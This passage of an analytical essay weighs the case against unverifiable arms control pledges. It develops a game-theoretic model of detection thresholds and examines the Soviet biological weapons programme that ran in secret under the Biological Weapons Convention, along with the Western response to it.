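The first argument that such agreements do harm is that compliance is unequal. The domestic pressures that supporters count among the benefits of a pledge, such as courts and a free press, are strongest in open societies. If a democracy and a dictatorship sign the same unverifiable promise, the democracy may be bound by its own institutions while very little binds the dictatorship. *A Cybersecurity Treaty?* (2011), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, goes further, arguing that because states can attack through computer networks and deny it, a state planning to cheat has good reason to call for a public treaty and "trap the unwary who take the treaty seriously".

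How much the honest side loses by complying depends on whether it wanted the weapon. McCauley and Payne report that Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, thought biological weapons too unpredictable to be much use for retaliation or deterrence. If he was right, the United States gave up little by keeping its promise, and it could still answer a biological attack by other means. States use cyber weapons all the time, so a state that gave them up may lose more.

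Refusing to sign would not remove the inequality either. Goldsmith himself noted that American lawyers already restrained the country's use of cyber weapons, and that its rivals could see this. Open societies also do not always behave better. Downs and colleagues note that Japan broke the Washington naval treaty systematically and often in secret, but that two American aircraft carriers also displaced nearly 36,000 tons each, against a limit of 33,000.

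Critics also say that a treaty gives a cheating state respectable cover. The state can answer accusations by pointing to its signature. The Biological Weapons Convention also encourages members to share equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes, and Guy Roberts (2003), in *Arms Control without Arms Control*, complained that countries seeking biological weapons were pressing richer ones for such technology. Iraq, a common example, signed the convention in 1972 and hid a weapons programme behind pharmaceutical research until inspectors arrived after the 1991 Gulf War.

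Iraq did not ratify the convention until 1991, however, so it was not a full party during those years. A vaccine factory would have been good cover even without the convention. Suppliers have not treated a signature as proof that a buyer is harmless. Since the early 1990s the Australia Group, an informal club of exporting states, has coordinated controls on equipment that could help make biological weapons, and its members can refuse sales to other parties to the convention.

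### Lowering one's guard

*False assurance* means lowering one's guard in the mistaken belief that an agreement is being kept. This is probably the most serious charge against unverifiable agreements, because it can make a useless agreement dangerous. Malcolm Wallop, a Republican senator from Wyoming who had advised on the SALT talks, made a version of this argument during the Cold War. He thought Washington was quibbling over the legal details of Soviet violations when it should have been asking what two decades of arms control had done to American military strength.

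The charge is hard to reconcile with the complaint that treaties ask for little. If SALT II allowed both sides to go ahead with roughly the weapons they had planned, it can't have disarmed the United States very much. Wallop could answer that hopes for arms control had already shrunk the plans. But a critic who says that the same treaty changed nothing and left the country defenceless needs to explain how both can be true.

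The simplest reply to the argument about false assurance is that a government can sign an agreement and still hedge by maintaining its defences, intelligence work and ability to respond. States did this after signing the Geneva Protocol. According to McCauley and Payne, France ran biological weapons research from 1921 to 1940, and Britain began work during the Second World War because it feared what Germany and Japan were doing. The protocol allowed this research, and the signatories' promises had plainly not made either country less wary.

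The American record after 1969 is less clear. The Pentagon halved its spending on biological research from $20 million to $10 million a year and limited the work to defence. Some cut was natural once the country had stopped making weapons, so we can't tell from the figures whether defences suffered. The cut also followed Nixon's own decision, before the convention existed. Spending rose sharply after anthrax letters killed five people in 2001. Roberts mentions more than $900 million in federal money to prepare state and local authorities for an attack. The United States was a member of the convention throughout, which suggests that fear influenced its defences more than its treaty commitments did. That is only partly reassuring, because the government was not hedging very well if it waited for an attack before spending the money.

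### After detection

Fred Iklé, a strategist who later ran the American arms control agency, studied how countries might respond to cheating in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960), written for the RAND research institute. He argued that the risk of detection would not deter a country from cheating unless that country expected the consequences to outweigh the gains. He considered four kinds of consequence: condemnation by world opinion, a political reaction in the injured country, military steps to restore the position that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that went further. If the injured country only catches up, the cheat has lost little and has enjoyed a head start.

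His January 1961 article, *After Detection—What?*, brought the argument to a wider public. Its central claim, quoted in the Foreign Service Journal (2009), was that "detecting violations is not enough", because the political and military response determines whether the violator gains.

Governments have several reasons not to respond to a violation. The leaders who negotiated the treaty would have to admit that it had failed, and their opponents would blame them for trusting the other side. Rearming costs money, and publishing the evidence may expose a spy. Downs and colleagues cite the historian Robert Kaufman on the naval treaty: the United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics limited its response to those it knew about or suspected. That record also weakens the view that the naval treaty was easy to check, because an observer who can recognise a cruiser in a shipyard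 may still misjudge its weight. Eighty years later John Bolton, a senior American arms control official, acknowledged that the United States had not used meetings of the convention to name every state it believed had a secret biological programme. It had spoken to several of them privately.

Private pressure is sometimes the better tactic, so public silence doesn't prove that nothing happened. Iklé's warning also applies to agreements with excellent inspections. The United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty in 2014 but did not leave the treaty until 2019. But the problem is worse without an agreed procedure for judging compliance, because the evidence is more likely to be secret and disputed, and a government that would rather not act can always say it isn't sure.

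### A taboo that breeds suspicion

McCauley and Payne argue that the taboo on biological weapons itself has perverse effects. They begin with Schelling and Halperin's principle that arms control should remove weapons that tempt either side to strike first. On this view, a state should worry most about what its rivals are able to do, because it can never be certain what they intend. The taboo does little to limit those abilities. It has made *using* disease as a weapon publicly unthinkable, and many states have given up the right to retaliate in kind that they once reserved under the Geneva Protocol. But the Biological Weapons Convention's ban on developing such weapons depends on a laboratory's purpose, which nobody can verify, so many states keep the skills and equipment to make them.

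The stigma adds to the danger by making it easier to justify attacking first. The more monstrous a weapon seems, the more a government fears that a hostile neighbour is hiding it. McCauley and Payne point to the American strategy of 2002, which endorsed acting against "rogue states" even if it was uncertain when and where they would attack. The United States invaded Iraq the following year, partly because of biological weapons that turned out not to exist.

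Their argument also shows that hedging creates risks. To prepare for an unknown germ, defensive scientists may have to study how an enemy would make it, usually in secret. Foreign governments see a rich country with many such laboratories and wonder what else goes on there. They may start similar work, which alarms the first country. Biodefence also carries risks at home. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an American army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001. Heavy hedging protects a state against false assurance but weakens the reassurance that its signature was supposed to give.

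Iraq is a doubtful example of what happens without inspection, because United Nations inspectors were working there until days before the invasion. They had found no biological weapons, and the war went ahead anyway. It is also hard to tell whether governments fear a broken taboo or the disease itself, since they would presumably dread a neighbour's plague bombs even if no one had ever condemned them. McCauley and Payne want states to keep the taboo and add limits on what laboratories can do, with inspectors to check them, so they object only to stopping at a pledge.

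### Settling for too little

The remaining objection is that an empty pledge takes the place of a better agreement. Ministers can announce success, the public loses interest, and diplomats move on to other problems. Roberts said that "the time for 'better-than-nothing' proposals is over", and preferred export controls, police cooperation, disease surveillance and pressure on violators.

However, he was criticising the inspection protocol, which the United States rejected in 2001 on the grounds that it would miss cheats and expose secrets. He called the convention itself, which has no inspections, a useful declaration that civilised countries reject these weapons, and he thought the norm remained strong because no country admitted to having them. Many people who oppose weak inspections likewise accept a promise without inspections, but object to inspections that would be presented as checking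 it but would fail to.

A critic who says that a pledge crowded out something better also has to show that something better was possible. The Geneva Protocol did not stop governments from agreeing to a chemical weapons treaty with inspectors in 1993. The American objections of 2001 would have remained even if the 1972 convention had never existed. The criticism is more plausible where governments could have agreed on checks but chose a quick declaration to avoid arguing over them.

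### Where the two sides part

Supporters and critics agree on more than their language suggests. They disagree mainly about four questions of fact, and the answers may differ by weapon.

1. Does signing change who pursues the weapon? If only uninterested states keep the promise, the agreement is close to useless. The most telling cases are governments that wanted the weapon, signed, and then gave it up for reasons that had something to do with the promise.

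2. Does signing weaken hedging? Much of the case for harm depends on this. Budgets for defence and intelligence before and after an agreement are better evidence than speeches about trust, although a fall in spending may have other causes.

3. Are cheats exposed, and do they then pay for it? Both have to happen. A defector's story that governments ignore deters nobody, and neither does the threat of harsh sanctions against cheating that never comes to light.

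4. Does the pledge help or block stronger rules? Supporters need to show that later negotiators built on it. Critics need evidence that governments used it as an excuse to go no further, at a time when a stronger agreement was within reach.

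## When a promise can hold without inspection: a worked model

A simple calculation shows how the points supporters and critics dispute fit together, and how large each effect would have to be to settle the argument. The numbers below are illustrative and chosen to keep the arithmetic easy; nobody has measured the real ones.

Game theorists have studied arms inspection in this way for decades. *Inspection games in arms control* defines an inspection game as a mathematical model in which an inspector checks whether another party is meeting a legal obligation it may want to break. An unverifiable agreement has no such inspector, so a cheat worries instead about *exposure*, which means others learning of the cheating, whether through intelligence, defectors, accidents, leaks or private investigators.

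### Does a state want the weapon if its rival abstains?

Suppose two states each decide whether to build a weapon. The table gives the value of each outcome to one of them, and the other state has the same preferences.

| Outcome | Coordination game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Neither state arms | 3 | 3 |
| This state arms alone | 2 | 5 |
| Both arm | 1 | 1 |
| Only the other arms | 0 | 0 |

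The columns differ only in the value of being the one armed state. In the coordination game, each state prefers restraint as long as the other abstains. The usual illustration is Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters all eat well if they work together, but one who leaves to chase a rabbit leaves the rest with nothing. *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) applies it to states that are content with the status quo and still struggle to cooperate.

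With these numbers, a state should abstain if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same. A pledge that raised its estimate from 40% to 60% would change its decision without any inspection. But the pledge may not be believed, because even a state that has decided to arm out of fear is better off if the other abstains, and so has a reason to promise restraint. A state that intends to keep its promise can make it more convincing by also doing something visible, such as closing a test range.

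In the prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by arming, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other abstains, and 1 instead of 0 if the other arms. So both arm and get 1, though each would get 3 if both abstained. If they face this choice only once, a promise to abstain changes nothing, because each state still gains by breaking it.

People can disagree about which game a real rivalry resembles. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would be so dangerous that it is a coordination game, which it calls a "trust dilemma". Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models an American–Chinese pause in advanced AI as a prisoner's dilemma. The two games differ in whether a government would rather win the race than have no race at all.

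### Promises that last for years

Rivals usually deal with each other for many years, so a state that cheats risks losing the other side's future restraint. Suppose two states in a prisoner's dilemma have promised not to arm. Each gets *R* a year while both keep the promise. A state that cheats gets *T* a year while its cheating goes undetected. If the other side discovers the cheating, it arms too, the agreement ends permanently, and each state gets *P* a year from then on.

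The yearly chance of exposure is *p*. The weight a government gives to next year is *d*, so if *d* is 0.9, a benefit next year is worth 90% of the same benefit now. Cheating may also bring a yearly domestic burden, *k*, such as the trouble of hiding a programme from legislators and finding scientists willing to break the law. Exposure may bring a one-time stigma penalty, *c*, the following year.

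Keeping the promise for ever is worth *R*/(1 − *d*) today. A state that cheats this year gets *T* − *k* now. If nobody notices, it can go back to keeping the promise next year and has lost nothing. If somebody does notice, its future is worth only *P*/(1 − *d*) − *c*. Keeping the promise therefore pays at least as well as cheating if

*R*/(1 − *d*) ≥ *T* − *k* + *d*[*p*(*P*/(1 − *d*) − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*R*/(1 − *d*)]

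Solving for *p* gives

*p* ≥ (1 − *d*)(*T* − *k* − *R*) / (*d*[*R* − *P* + (1 − *d*)*c*])

The right-hand side is the *detection threshold*, the yearly chance of exposure above which a state does better by keeping the promise than by cheating. At the threshold, it does equally well either way. The same threshold applies to a state that plans to cheat every year until someone catches it, because if cheating for one year would leave it no better off, cheating for more years wouldn't either.

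Take *R* = 3, *P* = 1 and *T* = 5 from the table, with *d* = 0.9 and no domestic or stigma costs. Cheating gains 2 this year. Exposure replaces a future worth 30 with one worth 10, and because the loss of 20 starts next year, it is worth 18 today. The threshold is 2 divided by 18, or 11%. Changing one number at a time gives these results:

| Change from the basic case | Detection threshold |
|---|---|
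| None | 11% |
| Domestic cost of cheating, *k* = 1 | 5.6% |
| Stigma on exposure, *c* = 5 | 8.9% |
| More tempting weapon, *T* = 10 | 39% |
| Less patient government, *d* = 0.7 | 43% |

An 11% chance of exposure is far below what most people would call verification, so an unverifiable promise can hold even between states tempted to cheat. But a risk high enough to deter cheating may still be too low to catch it reliably. At 11% a year, a state that cheated anyway would have a 31% chance of staying hidden for ten years. Similarly, in Gan's model, where both countries pay for monitoring, a 32% chance of catching a secret advance in time would be enough to deter it, yet a country that tried would still succeed 68% of the time. Those figures also depend on assumed payoffs, and the paper acknowledges that no evidence supports some of them.

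Domestic costs matter more in the model than stigma. A domestic cost of 1 halves the threshold, while stigma would have to reach 20 to do the same. This is because a cheat bears the domestic cost, *k*, every year for certain, but bears the stigma, *c*, only once and only after exposure. If *k* reaches 2, cheating is no longer worthwhile even if nobody will ever find out, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game. Supporters who stress laws, budgets and reluctant scientists therefore have a stronger argument about secret programmes than those who rely on stigma.

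The same arithmetic supports the complaint that only the honest side obeys. Suppose a democracy has a domestic cost of 1, a dictatorship has none, and each faces an 8% chance of exposure. The democracy keeps the promise because 8% is above its threshold of 5.6%, while the dictatorship cheats because its threshold is 11%. The real gap could be wider, because secrets are probably harder to keep in an open society. Domestic costs and stigma may count for little if the stakes are high enough. *The Manhattan Trap* expresses doubt that any realistic commitment could change the order of a state's preferences when its survival is at stake.

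The formula fits Jervis's more general argument in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* that states cooperate more readily if they gain little by exploiting each other, gain a lot from mutual restraint and lose a lot without it. Jervis also considered how much a state loses when it is exploited. The threshold leaves out this loss because it concerns only the would-be cheat, but the loss matters a great deal to a state deciding whether to trust another.

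Even above the threshold, restraint is not guaranteed, because both sides will arm if each expects the other to. Gan's model has the same second outcome. A pledge can help the two sides settle on restraint, and it may raise *k* or *c*. But if the chance of exposure is already high enough, rivals might reach the same restraint through an unspoken understanding.

### What the pledge is worth to an honest state

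A government deciding whether to sign doesn't know its rival's payoffs, so it can't calculate the rival's threshold. A rough estimate of the rival's behaviour is more useful to it. In the standard verification game, as Weissenberger (1991) describes it in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, both sides know each other's payoffs and only the evidence of cheating is unreliable. Weissenberger then considers uncertainty about the payoffs too.

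Let *q0* be the chance that the rival arms without the pledge, and *q1* the chance that it arms with it. *L* is the harm to the honest state if the rival arms, *H* is the extra harm if the honest state has lowered its guard, and *F* is the cost of its own restraint. Without the pledge, the expected harm is *q0L*. With it, the expected harm is *q1*(*L* + *H*) + *F*. The pledge is worth the difference:

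(*q0* − *q1*)*L* − *q1H* − *F*

Suppose the pledge cuts the rival's chance of arming from 60% to 50%, the harm if it arms would be 100, and the honest state never wanted the weapon, so *F* is 0. The lower chance of arming is worth 10. If the honest state relaxes its defences so much that *H* is 30, it loses 15 through false assurance and the pledge is worth −5. If it keeps up its defences so that *H* is only 5, the pledge is worth +7.5. The two effects cancel out when *H* is 20.

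In this model, a pledge that doesn't affect the rival can never have a positive value, and it does harm if the honest state relaxes or gives up something useful. Hedging helps, but it can also weaken the pledge. McCauley and Payne warned that secret defensive laboratories alarm other governments. Suppose work in such laboratories keeps *H* down to 5 but frightens the rival enough to raise *q1* from 50% to 58%. The pledge is then worth −0.9. The formula leaves out the money a government saves by cutting its defences, which is a benefit if the rival is keeping its word.

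Each symbol corresponds to something that supporters and critics dispute:

| Symbol | Disputed point |
|---|---|
| *q0* − *q1* | Does signing change who pursues the weapon, or attract only states that never wanted it? |
| *H* | Does signing make governments lower their guard? |
| *F* | Do honest signatories give up anything useful? |
| *L* | How much damage could a cheat do? |
| *p* | Does cheating come to light? |
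| *P* | Does the other side respond, and how much does that hurt the cheat? |
| *c* | Does stigma cost the cheat anything? |
| *k* | Do laws and institutions at home get in the way of cheating? |
| *T* | How useful is the weapon to a state that has it alone? |
| *R* | How much do both sides gain from restraint? |
| *d* | Do governments care enough about the future to give up a quick advantage? |

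People disagree about whether a pledge leads to stronger rules or blocks them, and the model has no separate variable for this. A pledge that led to inspections would raise *p* later, while one that governments used as an excuse to avoid inspections would keep it low. Either effect could outweigh everything else in the calculation.

### False accusations, many parties and cheating that nobody answers

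The model assumes that nobody accuses an innocent state. Suppose instead that each year there is a 5% chance that one side wrongly concludes the other has cheated and ends the agreement. A state then has less reason to keep its promise, because it may be punished anyway. In the basic case, the detection threshold rises from 11% to 21%. The agreement also has a 40% chance of collapsing within ten years even if nobody cheats. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, similarly note that agreements become harder to sustain as false alarms become more common.

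A government that demands stronger evidence before making an accusation will miss more real cheating. Schelling argued in *The strategy of conflict* (1960) that, for a given amount of spending, reducing one kind of error increases the other. American officials wanted evidence of Soviet behaviour that left no room for doubt. O'Neill, in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, used a simple model to show that a system with more ambiguous results could still be better at deterring violations and avoiding false alarms. For instance, if a system deters nearly everyone, a suspicious reading is more likely to be a mistake.

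The model also has only two parties. Lamberth and Scharre think that agreements are easier when fewer countries need to join, and that the Cold War treaties benefited from needing only two superpowers. If twenty states each have a 97% chance of keeping a promise, the chance that all of them do is only 54%. Punishment is also harder with many parties. Ending a treaty because one cheated would free all the others to arm, and each government may hope that another will take the trouble to respond.

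Finally, the model assumes that exposure always brings a lasting response. If the other side responds to only half the cheating it discovers, the threshold doubles to 22%. If it responds to only a tenth, even certain exposure would not deter cheating. Iklé warned of this problem with unanswered violations. Deterrence is also weaker if the response is temporary, and the threshold is 27% if the two sides return to the agreement after five years.

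The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute sceptical of arms control, claims that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. That is a partisan judgement, but it fits the case of the INF Treaty, which the United States left five years after publicly accusing Russia of violating it.

A government may also have good reasons not to carry out its threat. In Gan's model, a country that catches a rival cheating restarts its own AI programme only if the strategic position it recovers is worth more than the extra cost and danger. With Gan's numbers, the recovered position is worth 1.2 and the extra cost and danger come to 0.8, so restarting is worthwhile. If racing were dangerous enough, the rival would no longer believe the threat to race, and the risk of exposure would deter it much less.

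### Why states refuse inspection

The obvious way to raise *p* is to let inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman explain why states so often refuse. In their model, one state may arm and another watches it. In a "closed deal", the watching state relies on its own intelligence. As with the detection threshold, this works only if that intelligence is good enough compared with the temptation to cheat. Otherwise the two states need an "open deal", in which the state being watched helps the other to monitor it.

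Coe and Vaynman show that if openness revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states in their model could always make an open deal, however strong the temptation, and monitoring would never have to be perfect. But inspectors also see things that would help an attacker. A deal therefore needs enough openness to show that a state is complying, but not so much that its rival would rather use what it learns than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions.

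Britain faced this problem between the world wars. The Admiralty feared inspections would reveal that some stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level". France might then have realised that Britain's promise to defend it against Germany was worth little. Britain resisted the inspections that limits on armies and air forces would have required because it wanted to hide weakness, not cheating.

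Spies could recognise warships in the shipyard, and the ships took years to build, so rivals had time to respond to cheating. The Admiralty knew that small breaches of the tonnage limits could escape notice but expected to find out about large ones. This partly answers the objection that American intelligence missed most of Japan's violations, because exposure has to be likely only for cheating that would change the balance of power. Many small breaches could still add up to such a change.

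Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most striking case. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, most often at sites connected with Saddam Hussein's safety. He lived in palaces big enough to hide weapons work, and the office that had hidden the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Recordings of his meetings show officials discussing whether inspections would endanger the regime.

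Coe and Vaynman go further and conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened without this conflict between openness and security. That is doubtful, because the United States invaded even though months of renewed inspections had found no banned biological weapons.

Governments can also use security as an excuse. In the 1980s, Soviet political leaders decided that their generals were resisting inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The Americans had demanded inspections "anytime anywhere" and then realised that they couldn't accept them at home. The INF Treaty became possible after negotiators limited the most intrusive inspections to one factory on the Soviet side, where a sensor could identify banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones.

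Coe and Vaynman chose cases that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. This shows that the problem affected some very large arms races, but not how often it was the main reason negotiations failed. They also had to judge how serious the security risk was in each case from what officials said, and they already knew how the talks had ended.

Their theory still helps explain why exposure is often a cheat's main worry in biology, computing and AI. Vaynman and Volpe expect adequate inspection in these fields to reveal too many unrelated secrets. Lamberth and Scharre point out that even if a state did admit inspectors, it could change its software as soon as they left. Daley adds that better tools for analysing monitoring data would catch more violations but also reveal more secrets, which could make governments less willing to share the data.

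Coe and Vaynman suggest that a trusted third party could inspect a state and report only whether it was complying, if both sides believed the inspectors were impartial and included no spies. They also expect agreements to be easier as sensors improve and between states with more open societies. Better sensors and greater openness would also make cheating more likely to be exposed under a pledge without inspections.

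## Did the biological weapons ban restrain states or shelter a cheat?

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969, more than two years before the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature, and asked the Soviet Union for nothing in return. He was giving up a serious capability. The programme employed around 3,400 people during the Cold War, according to *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb* (Poor Toulabi, 2021), a study of which states have sought chemical and biological weapons. By the late 1950s the programme was focusing on ways to spread disease over large areas.

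### Why Washington signed without inspections

Vietnam is part of the explanation. American forces there were using tear gas in combat and spraying herbicides on crops and forests, and *Biological Weapons*, a 2011 essay by Leitenberg, describes the pressure this created. The administration wanted a free hand in the war, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff insisted on keeping chemical weapons. Renouncing biological weapons answered some of the criticism without restricting the conduct of the war or giving up chemical weapons.

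The strategic argument concerned the spread of biological weapons, which very few countries had in 1969. The United States could already destroy cities with nuclear weapons, so biological weapons added little to its power, but they could add a great deal to the power of a country with no nuclear weapons. The United States was therefore better off if nobody had them. It could disarm without reassurance about the Soviet Union because it could answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons.

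Earlier talks had always dealt with chemical and biological weapons together. Cross (2021) reports that British officials wanted to ban both but thought they should be handled separately, starting with biological weapons. The Soviet Union opposed separating them until 1971. The British draft would have banned research and provided for on-site verification. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg 2014) notes that the Americans and Soviets deleted both provisions when they negotiated the final text.

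Washington had little reason to insist on inspections. Moscow had long resisted foreign inspectors, and the treaty required the United States to give up only weapons it was already destroying. This reasoning was weakest in its estimate of the harm a cheat could do (*L* in the worked model). American officials based that estimate on the weapons they had just discarded, but Soviet scientists were about to try to develop better ones.

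### The Soviet decision to expand

The Soviet programme began in 1928 and was struggling by the late 1960s. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, cites a scientist from the programme who recalled that the military command had considered closing it. Many senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made it pointless. Soviet biology was also backward, because Stalin and Khrushchev had supported the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics.

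Yuri Ovchinnikov and Colonel-General Yefim Smirnov rescued the Soviet biological weapons programme, arguing that the Americans would surely use genetic engineering to make weapons. Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the Politburo, wanted the country to catch up in the field and believed that only the armed forces could get him the money. He is supposed to have said that the Central Committee would never pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas allows that the quotation may be apocryphal, but nearly all the former weapons scientists he interviewed agreed that Ovchinnikov had been the most influential advocate. Smirnov ran the military side of the programme and needed a reason to keep it going.

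Zilinskas dates the Soviet decision to expand the biological weapons programme to some time between 1969 and 1971, and Leitenberg puts the Central Committee's approval at the very end of 1971. Both dates fall before Soviet leaders signed the treaty in April 1972, and Leitenberg's falls just after their diplomats had agreed to the ban. This timing rules out the simplest version of each side's case, that the prospect of signing held Moscow back or that the treaty led it into a programme it would otherwise have done without.

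The lack of inspection may still have made the plan more attractive. Zilinskas thinks six factors lay behind the decision, including the high probability of keeping the programme secret. Secrecy would allow the Soviet Union to take an enemy by surprise while appearing to comply with the ban. But Soviet officials were very secretive even about weapons that no treaty covered, so they would probably have hidden much of this work anyway.

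Most of the new work took place inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that answered to a directorate of the General Staff. The Soviet Union had a large industry that used microbes to make medicines and food supplements, which gave Biopreparat a believable cover. A published decree of 1974 also promoted biotechnology for medicine, farming and industry. An outsider who learned of a new institute with fermenters and many microbiologists could have taken it for part of this civilian work.

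Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 Soviet research, development and production sites, plus a test range on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight of the sites were mobilisation plants, which together could have begun producing agents by the thousand tons within a year if the leadership expected a major war. Poor Toulabi puts the peak workforce at 65,000, about nineteen times the American one.

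The treaty did make the Soviet programme harder to run. Officials classified it more highly than nuclear weapons because it was about to become illegal, and only a few people on the General Staff knew of it. Keeping the weapons secret also meant they could not serve as a deterrent. These were domestic costs of cheating (*k* in the model), but they were too small to stop the programme. In June 1975 a Soviet diplomat assured the disarmament conference in Geneva that his country had no biological agents or weapons.

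### An outbreak and a defector

Western governments knew little about any of this. American intelligence on the Soviet programme was thin before 1972, meagre and often dubious in the 1970s, and only somewhat better in the 1980s, according to Leitenberg and Zilinskas's 2012 book, as summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

The first strong clue that the Soviet Union was violating the ban came in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military production plant in Sverdlovsk. The wind carried them over part of the city and then over six villages, and more than 60 people died. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. The United States asked for an explanation in 1980 and did not believe the answer, but some American scientists found the meat story plausible for years, because anthrax occurs naturally in livestock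 and no foreign investigator could examine the victims or the plant. Meanwhile the Soviet military moved the production work to Kazakhstan.

The doubts ended when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a leading Biopreparat laboratory, defected to Britain in 1989. (Leitenberg says late October and Zilinskas says March.) Pasechnik could describe the organisation from the inside, which no one could do from satellite photographs or a cluster of deaths.

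By then the Soviet Union had been breaking the treaty for about fourteen years. In the basic version of the model, an 11% yearly chance of exposure was just enough to deter cheating. At that rate, a cheat would stay hidden for fourteen years about one time in five, and at 5%, about half the time. We can't infer the real chance from one case, and Sverdlovsk could count as an earlier, partial exposure. But this was the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of people who might have talked. Smaller programmes are harder to find, and Carus (2018) observes in *Biological Weapons* that outsiders identified many of them only after they had ended.

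### Did the treaty make the West less careful?

American spending on biological defence, which had been cut after Nixon's decision, rose six-fold between 1980 and 1986. The rise began after Sverdlovsk and well before Pasechnik's defection, and the United States belonged to the convention throughout. So membership did not prevent the government from rebuilding its defences once it became suspicious. But spending was lowest while the Soviet programme was growing, although the cuts had begun before the treaty existed.

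The intelligence record supports critics of the treaty less than they might expect. The United States knew little about the Soviet programme even before the treaty, so the treaty can't have caused that ignorance. It may have discouraged efforts to learn more, but this is hard to check because Leitenberg and Zilinskas believe that an unknown number of CIA reports on the subject are still secret.

Washington's declassifications are better evidence of carelessness. During the 1970s it released many documents about its old weapons, and Soviet engineers seem to have used them. One Soviet bomblet closely resembled a declassified American design. A government that thought a rival still had a biological weapons programme is unlikely to have published such documents. But Leitenberg complains that the Pentagon had been just as careless in 1962, when it had its own biological programme and there was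 no treaty to give it a false sense of security.

Chemical weapons offer a rough comparison, because states could still legally stockpile them. Harold Brown, the US defence secretary from 1977 to 1981, and Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, thought the Soviet Union would probably use chemical weapons in a major war. Zilinskas says that Soviet deception had led American officials to exaggerate this threat. American officials therefore overestimated the Soviet chemical threat and underestimated the biological one. False assurance from the biological weapons ban would have produced this result, but so would Soviet policy without any treaty, since Moscow exaggerated its chemical strength and hid its biological work.

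Leitenberg reports that American defence officials in the 1980s considered the convention impossible to verify and thought an inspection system would only "lull" the country into a false sense of security.

### What exposure cost Moscow

In March 1990 the American and British governments jointly asked the Soviet Union to end the programme. Between May 1990 and July 1991, President Bush, Prime Minister Thatcher and other senior figures privately pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister to close it on as many as fifteen occasions, without success. Politburo documents show that Gorbachev knew about the programme, though he repeatedly denied it to them. His officials had discussed destroying the stockpile as early as 1986 while keeping the rest of the programme, but destruction apparently did not begin until late 1989.

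The private approach is understandable, since a public scandal might have helped Gorbachev's opponents while he was negotiating over German reunification, agreeing to deep cuts in other weapons and losing power. Neither government complained to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. Fred Iklé had warned of this kind of weak response thirty years earlier.

Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, admitted in 1992 under American pressure that the programme had existed and had continued until March of that year. He promised to abolish it and dismiss the officers in charge, but he left them in their jobs. That September Russia agreed to open its military laboratories to American and British visitors. Its negotiators then dragged out discussions on access until the talks ended in 1996.

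Efforts went better at the civilian sites that had belonged to Biopreparat and the agriculture ministry. American and European programmes paid to convert them, and visitors from those programmes could see that the work there had become peaceful. The three main military laboratories stayed closed to outsiders. When Vladimir Putin succeeded Yeltsin, Russia went back to saying that the Soviet Union had done only defensive research.

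Exposure therefore brought Moscow embarrassment, some outside access and foreign aid, but no lasting penalty. The treaty did give the accusers a clear basis for their demands. If Moscow had never signed, it could have answered that its weapons were legal. But without the Soviet collapse, the accusations probably would not have ended even the civilian part of the program.

In the worked model, the threat that the other side will arm too deters cheating, but the United States had no wish to make biological weapons again, whatever the Soviet Union did. That reluctance made the treaty easy for Washington to sign, but it also removed the most natural punishment for breaking it, and nobody had agreed on another.

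### Soviet suspicion and American deception

Every former Soviet weapons scientist whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had been told in KGB briefings that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union must do the same. If Soviet leaders believed this, they may have been in something like the coordination game, and better reassurance might have changed their minds. If they did not believe it, the briefings were an excuse, and reassurance would not have helped.

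Soviet officials had some reason to believe that the United States was continuing its biological weapons work in secret. A secret Soviet decree of August 1967 cited a large American programme, which did exist then. In 1970 an American army journal ran a lead article on "ethnic weapons", meaning agents that would harm some populations more than others. In the Soviet Union such an article would have signalled official approval, and Soviet readers may well have assumed that this one did too. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons buildings that were being converted into cancer laboratories, and complained that the visit was superficial. The theory in Moscow was that the Americans had closed these sites and moved the work to universities and private companies.

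From 1965 the FBI and the army also ran a campaign to mislead Soviet intelligence about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they had a double agent claim that a secret offensive programme was continuing. The CIA and the National Security Council only found out in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

These messages reached Moscow while Soviet officials were deciding what to do. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the campaign "a horrendous mistake" that may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief. Writing alone two years later, Leitenberg concluded that the campaign had not affected the decision. He relied on interviews with Soviet officials and scientists, and on Central Committee papers that never refer to it. But those papers date from 1986 to 1992, and it would not be surprising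 if they did not mention a report from 1970. All the documents on the original decision from the time it was made remain closed.

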